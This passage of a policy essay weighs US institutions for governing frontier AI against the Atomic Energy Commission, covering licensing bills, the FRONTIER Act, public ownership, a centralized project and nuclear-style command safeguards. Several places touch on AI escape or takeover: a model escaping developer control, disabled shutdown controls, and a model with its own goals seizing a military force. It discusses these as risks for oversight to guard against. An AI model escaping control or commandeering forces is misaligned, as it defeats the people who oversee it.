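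Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models has a better chance in court. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. The government would have to justify each refusal, but it would not have to prove that disaster was imminent. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, because the training might indirectly support their violence.

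In their view, neither system could rest on an executive order alone. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act would not be enough, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of things the country needs, not to restrict access to them.

### Export controls

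Export law already lets the government require a licence to export a private company's methods or weights, even if the government doesn't own them. The Commerce Department used this power against Fable and Mythos in June 2026. It had tried a more systematic approach in January 2025, when it added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its control list. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop that rule.

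Export controls have a much narrower purpose than atomic secrecy. They restrict what foreigners can obtain, but Americans can still share the technology with each other. They also generally exempt technology that is already public, and the January 2025 rule accordingly left out open-weight models.

| | Can the government classify it now? | Can export controls restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | Generally not, because it is public |
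| A company's unpublished methods | Only if the government owns or controls them | Yes, with a licence requirement for sharing them with foreigners |
| Weights of a closed commercial model | Only if the government owns or controls them | Yes, though it is doubtful that using the model counts as an export |
| Government test results | Yes | Seldom needed, since the government can classify them |

The exemption creates an odd incentive to publish. A company may need a licence to send secret weights to a partner abroad, but the ordinary rules may no longer apply if it publishes them. Congress could close this gap, but a law against publishing weights would raise the constitutional questions that the exemption largely avoids.

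### Would secrecy be worth it?

The graphite paper is the best evidence in favour of secrecy, because scientists withheld a single result at the right moment and a dangerous rival took a worse path. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing, concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

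Secrecy also failed against spies with legitimate access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed every security check and still gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. An AI company whose staff all had clearances would be better protected against careless employees and obvious infiltrators, but not necessarily against someone like Fuchs.

Strict rules about who could know what slowed work on the Manhattan Project. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without these rules, American scientists would have realised in 1940 that a uranium bomb was practical. British scientists, who shared information more freely, realised this in 1941. Szilard disliked the rules and may have exaggerated, but he added that colleagues had deliberately broken them to avoid delays.

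The AEC's treatment of centrifuges shows how secrecy can harm industry. The AEC stopped private American research on them in the 1960s, while European companies carried on. By 2013 the only enrichment plant left in the United States was European-owned. Secrecy contributed to this by removing the companies that might have competed with the Europeans, but it was not the only cause, since the AEC's own centrifuge work continued for years.

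Secrecy also hindered critics outside the government. In 1978 Morland persuaded Congressman Ronald Dellums to send the Department of Energy questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. In AI, independent researchers have found many of the weaknesses in models' safeguards, and a broad secrecy law could stop them from telling the public or each other.

Open publication also helps competitors. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that nearly all leading language models have since used, and every competitor could use it immediately. But keeping methods private has not delayed competitors for long. DeepSeek soon matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, although OpenAI had not published its training method.

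Design secrets mattered less for the bomb than officials feared, because a country that knew Morland's principles still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. A company that learns a new training method likewise needs thousands of chips to use it. But a thief who steals a model's weights can run a copy on a single server. Secrecy would therefore be most useful for the weights of the few most dangerous models, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect.

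## Would an atomic energy commission for AI work?

In 2026 several members of Congress proposed new federal bodies for AI, some modelled on nuclear regulation. None would have all the powers that Congress gave the AEC. The proposals follow three designs: a civilian agency that regulates private companies, public ownership of those companies, and a single government project to build AI.

| | Civilian regulator | Public ownership | Government project |
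|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | Private companies | The government, wholly or partly | The government |
| Who supplies the armed forces | The companies, under contract | The same companies, with the government as both seller and buyer | The project |
| Who can refuse a military use | The companies | Directors chosen by private shareholders, if any remain | The project's board, if Congress gives it that power |
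| Who checks the executive | Courts and Congress | Mainly Congress | The board and Congress |

### A civilian regulator

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the law professor Cass Sunstein proposed a body outwardly much like the AEC, with five members and a chair. It could investigate AI companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of opening, perhaps in public and classified versions. In some cases it would have to consult the Secretary of Defense, so civilians would make the decisions with military advice, as in 1946. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models.

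Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, would go further. His *AI for the People* (Khanna, 2026) called for a federal agency to regulate AI "like we do with nuclear energy or aviation". In September he gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, much as the 1954 atomic law required one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Independent auditors would work inside every leading AI company and report to the agency. Employees who disabled a model's safeguards or shutdown controls could face criminal charges. The bill would also ban models that improve themselves without human involvement until the agency approved such work.

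The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which would not require models to be licensed. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office (2026) says the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold and more than two and a half times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

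The bill's requirements increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Anyone who trains a covered model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly outside audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, who could access their unredacted records at any time.

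A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

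These checks were missing in June 2026, when Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos by private letter. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal body, including Commerce, the NSA and the Pentagon, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials could still try to give a different reason, such as export control.

Other bills would give similar powers to different departments. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. MeriTalk reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a cabinet-level agency for advanced AI. All these bodies would be civilian, so if Congress passed one of the bills and gave that body the job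 of deciding which models need attention, it would reverse the President's choice of the NSA.

A regulator would not settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The companies would still own their models, sell them to the armed forces and decide which contracts to refuse. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. If the Pentagon used a model in a lawful cyberattack, the harm would not count, however large. The bill would therefore give civilians control over what companies release, but not over how the armed forces use it.

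### Can a commission still be independent?

The 1946 Act protected atomic energy commissioners from dismissal over policy disagreements. Congress can no longer count on being able to protect members of an AI commission in the same way. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The case began when President Trump dismissed the trade commission's two Democrats, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026).

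The Court had upheld the trade commissioners' protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts on that precedent: "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it". The law firm Gibson Dunn reads the new decision as covering any agency with several members that exercises executive power (*Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*). That would almost certainly include an AI commission that made rules and fined companies.

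The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her post while her case continued. In an earlier order, the Court had set the Federal Reserve apart partly because it followed in the tradition of the country's first national banks. A new AI commission would have no such history. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make such a commission independent. He suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

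Presidents can also weaken an agency without dismissing anyone. In 2025 the White House required the President's budget office to review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, ordered the commission to license reactors faster, and told it to consult the Pentagon and the Energy Department on radiation limits, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*. A president could do the same to an AI commission.

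The ruling weakens the FRONTIER Act least, because the Secretary of Commerce was never independent. The bill relies on deadlines, written reasons and courts, which a president cannot dismiss. These protect companies from a president who is too severe, but they do little to stop one who is too lenient towards a favoured company, since no court could readily force the Secretary to act on a verifier's warning. Congress could partly solve this by requiring verifiers to send their warnings to Congress as well.

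### Public ownership

Sanders has also argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. In June 2026 some Trump administration officials were reportedly discussing government shares in, or profit-sharing with, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Adam Thierer, a critic of both ideas, describes them in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

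Owning half of a company could bring the government a lot of money and very little control, or the reverse, depending on whether the shares carried votes. With exactly half the votes, the government could block decisions but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass any. The price would depend on whether the government bought existing shares from their owners or Congress required the company to issue new ones. If the shares were new, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, which would halve every existing owner's stake.

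In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies outright and pay their owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and control of it as a question of sovereignty. He notes that France paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s, and he rejects that model.

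American law makes his plan very hard to carry out. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and in 1946 Congress promised to pay private owners of fissile material. The Defense Production Act originally let the President requisition property, with compensation, but that part lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

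Compensation would be far more expensive than in 1946. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. At that price, half of OpenAI alone would have cost $250 billion, more than five times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. Congress could perhaps reduce the cost by collecting shares as a tax, but the owners would certainly argue in court that this amounted to confiscation.

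Public ownership also does less for civilian control than it seems to. If an appointee of the President had controlled Anthropic's board in February 2026, the company could hardly have refused the terms of the President's Secretary of Defense. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have disappeared without a public argument. The government would also profit from sales by companies it was supposed to regulate, a conflict of interest that helped discredit the AEC.

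Partial ownership could work better if Congress gave the public a share of the profits but no voting rights. That would answer Sanders's concern about who benefits from AI, but would not help resolve the question of military use.

### One government project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. It recommended long-term contracts with private AI and data centre companies, along with priority for their supplies, rather than the government laboratories the name suggests. The plan was meant to speed up the acquisition of AI. It left ownership with the companies and included none of the AEC's powers over anyone else.

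*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines an outright government monopoly, in which the government would develop AGI in a single project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether the United States should have such a monopoly. The government might not need to take over any company. Under some readings of the Defense Production Act, the President could compel companies to accept contracts and could control the distribution of chips, so that nobody outside the project had enough computing power to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this use of the law is contested, especially without support from Congress.

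Her main safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. The board's refusal would be binding, unlike the recommendation of the AEC's scientific advisers against the hydrogen bomb, which Truman overruled. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and an employee with a safety concern could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case.

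The project would test its models at fixed intervals, whenever a listed dangerous ability appeared, and each time it increased its effective computing power by a set factor. Effective computing power also counts gains from better methods. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's safety policy set this factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If the project's effective computing power grew sixteenfold, a factor of two would produce four rounds of tests, a factor of four would produce two, and a factor of six would produce only one.

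Urgent warnings would go straight to the board and senior officials. Her model is the CRITIC system, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for warnings to the President. In its first year, the system cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

*Slaughter* weakens this plan more than it weakens the others. A board that can stop a federal project exercises executive power, so the President could probably dismiss its members for using that power. Congress would have to rely on something the President does not control, such as its own power to withhold money or a rule requiring the project to report every dismissal and every rejected safety warning to a congressional committee.

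The Energy Department would be the obvious host. It already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers, guarded sites and staff with security clearances. In July 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy proposed that the laboratories test advanced AI for nuclear dangers, such as producing secret weapons information (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Testing other people's models would suit the department's expertise, though it is a much smaller job than building the world's most capable model.

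A civilian agency would not keep the project out of military hands for long if the armed forces needed its models quickly. The AEC lost custody of the bombs largely because a civilian could not release them fast enough. The Pentagon could make the same argument about AI models, and a copy of a model's weights is easier to hand over than a bomb.

### Who would do the work?

All these plans need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points out that NIST, where the government's civilian testers work, builds consensus on standards and is not a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the same department as NIST, but according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, only a single line in the definitions establishes the post of under secretary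 for AI security. That official would have to write the rules for safety plans, license the verifiers, and decide when a developer has changed a model enough for it to count as new.

The bill would reduce the effect of the shortage by leaving most of the technical work to the private verifiers, which could pay much more than the government. But the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need one, so a verifier that lost a client might lose much of its income. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. A stronger remedy would be for the under secretary to assign verifiers to companies and collect the fees.

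Sunstein raises the possibility of making AI companies fund his commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The money would help only if Congress also let the commission pay more than ordinary federal salaries.

A government project has two advantages in recruiting researchers. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, and their employees are not bound by the federal pay scale. If the project controlled the chips, researchers who wanted to work on the largest models could not do so anywhere else in the country. But they could still move abroad or refuse to work for the government.

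### The charge that regulators stifle technology

Thierer argues that government ownership would replace competition with politics, because officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. The AEC's treatment of private centrifuge research lends his warning some support.

Opponents of an AI regulator can point to nuclear power under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through 1978, then ordered no more for about three decades. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. This is good evidence that legislators of both parties thought the regulator had become too restrictive.

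The evidence that regulation killed the nuclear industry is weaker. Reactor orders collapsed when electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing had become expensive. The two reactors that Georgia's Vogtle power station added in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. They had their licences by 2012, and much of the delay came afterwards, from poor construction and the bankruptcy of the company that designed them. Aviation, Khanna's other model, grew enormously under a regulator that must approve every new type of airliner.

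Public ownership does not always hold a technology back. France's state-owned utility connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999. But the utility mostly repeated a few proven designs. AI developers still change their methods every few months, so a government that chose the wrong method would do more damage.

The nuclear comparison does show a danger in licensing. The public blames a regulator for an accident it allowed, but rarely for a useful product it delayed, so its officials have a reason to be slow. A year's delay matters much more for a model that its developer will replace within a year than for a reactor that will run for sixty. This objection applies most strongly to Khanna's plan to license training. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers release a model without waiting for permission, and to Sunstein's commission, which would weigh the costs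 of its rules against their benefits.

### A new McMahon committee?

By late November 2026, none of the leading proposals had reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and several committees claimed jurisdiction over AI regulation, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). The chair of the House Energy Committee had said in September that the FRONTIER Act would not advance. Its sponsors later released a revised outline in which the Senate would have to confirm the head of the new AI office.

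Some senators want to avoid the existing committees, as Brien McMahon did in 1945. In September Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a select committee on AI with members and leaders from both parties and the power to compel testimony (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for one (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

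The idea then became part of a contest for the Senate leadership. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer of New York for majority leader. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the Senate should consider a select committee to "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)).

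Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint committee of both chambers, which would develop legislation while the existing committees kept their oversight of the industry. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's scientific advisory office, which closed in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs for months and would be ready in January (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer's approach may well be faster, since a new committee has to find members, staff and an office before it can draft legislation, but it leaves the rivalry between committees in place.

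McMahon's committee succeeded because it could write its own bill and send it to the full Senate. Gallego wants his committee to produce "actionable legislative recommendations", which other committees might then have to turn into law. Hickenlooper's wording suggests a similar role. Such a committee could still learn the science and hear from people who disagreed, as McMahon's did in its first weeks, but it would have no way to get a bill past a hostile committee chair.

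Congress sent every atomic energy bill to one permanent committee. Doing the same for AI would be much harder, because AI affects nearly everything Congress regulates, including hospitals, schools and banks. Congress could more easily give a joint committee a narrow subject, such as frontier models and their military use, and a legal right to be kept informed about it.

McMahon also had Republican support from the start. Hickenlooper told his fellow Democrats that a select committee would help make theirs the party Americans trust on AI. That argument may persuade Democrats, but President Trump can veto any bill they pass, and they would need many Republican votes to override him.

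### Safeguards from nuclear command

Whichever agency supplies the armed forces with AI, somebody will command the systems that use it. In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that such command could concentrate power in a new way. Commanders depend on thousands of people, who can question a mistaken order or refuse one that is clearly illegal. Autonomous weapons would replace many of those people. One pilot can already direct several drones, and a future commander might direct a whole force through layers of AI. A hacker, a plotter inside the government or a model with goals of its own could then gain control of the force by taking over a single point near the top of the chain of command.

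Nuclear states have long had to protect overwhelming force controlled by a few people, and Torges sorts their methods into three groups. One is "integrity of command", which means ensuring that weapons respond only to genuine orders. The coded locks that President Kennedy ordered for bombs in Europe did this. A drone could similarly reject any order without a valid digital signature.

"Containment" limits how much of the force one failure can affect. Suppose that a command system has a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a given year. If it controls everything, that is also the chance of losing the whole force. If ten independent systems each control a tenth, the chance of losing at least one rises to

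1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent,

but the chance of losing more than half the force in the same year falls to about one in five billion. The calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. If all ten run the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all. A single government project would make that more likely, whereas buying models from several companies would reduce the risk.

Torges calls the remaining group "soundness of command". These methods guard against a bad order from a legitimate commander, by requiring a second person's agreement or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Commanders have good reason to adopt the other safeguards, which protect their control, but they tend to resist this one because it limits them, and it usually can't be adopted without their consent. In American nuclear practice, likewise, two officers must act together to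 launch a missile, but nobody has to agree with the President's decision to order an attack.

Developers could train military models to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as soldiers must, but someone would have to decide which orders are clearly unlawful. If private companies decided, the Pentagon would object as it did to Anthropic's limits, and with more reason, because a refusal during a battle could get people killed. If a government project decided, the executive branch would be setting the limits on its own orders.

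Congress could set some of the limits itself. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026)). Such a law would apply whether the model came from an Energy Department laboratory, a company half owned by the public, or Anthropic. The Pentagon could not rewrite it the way it can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.
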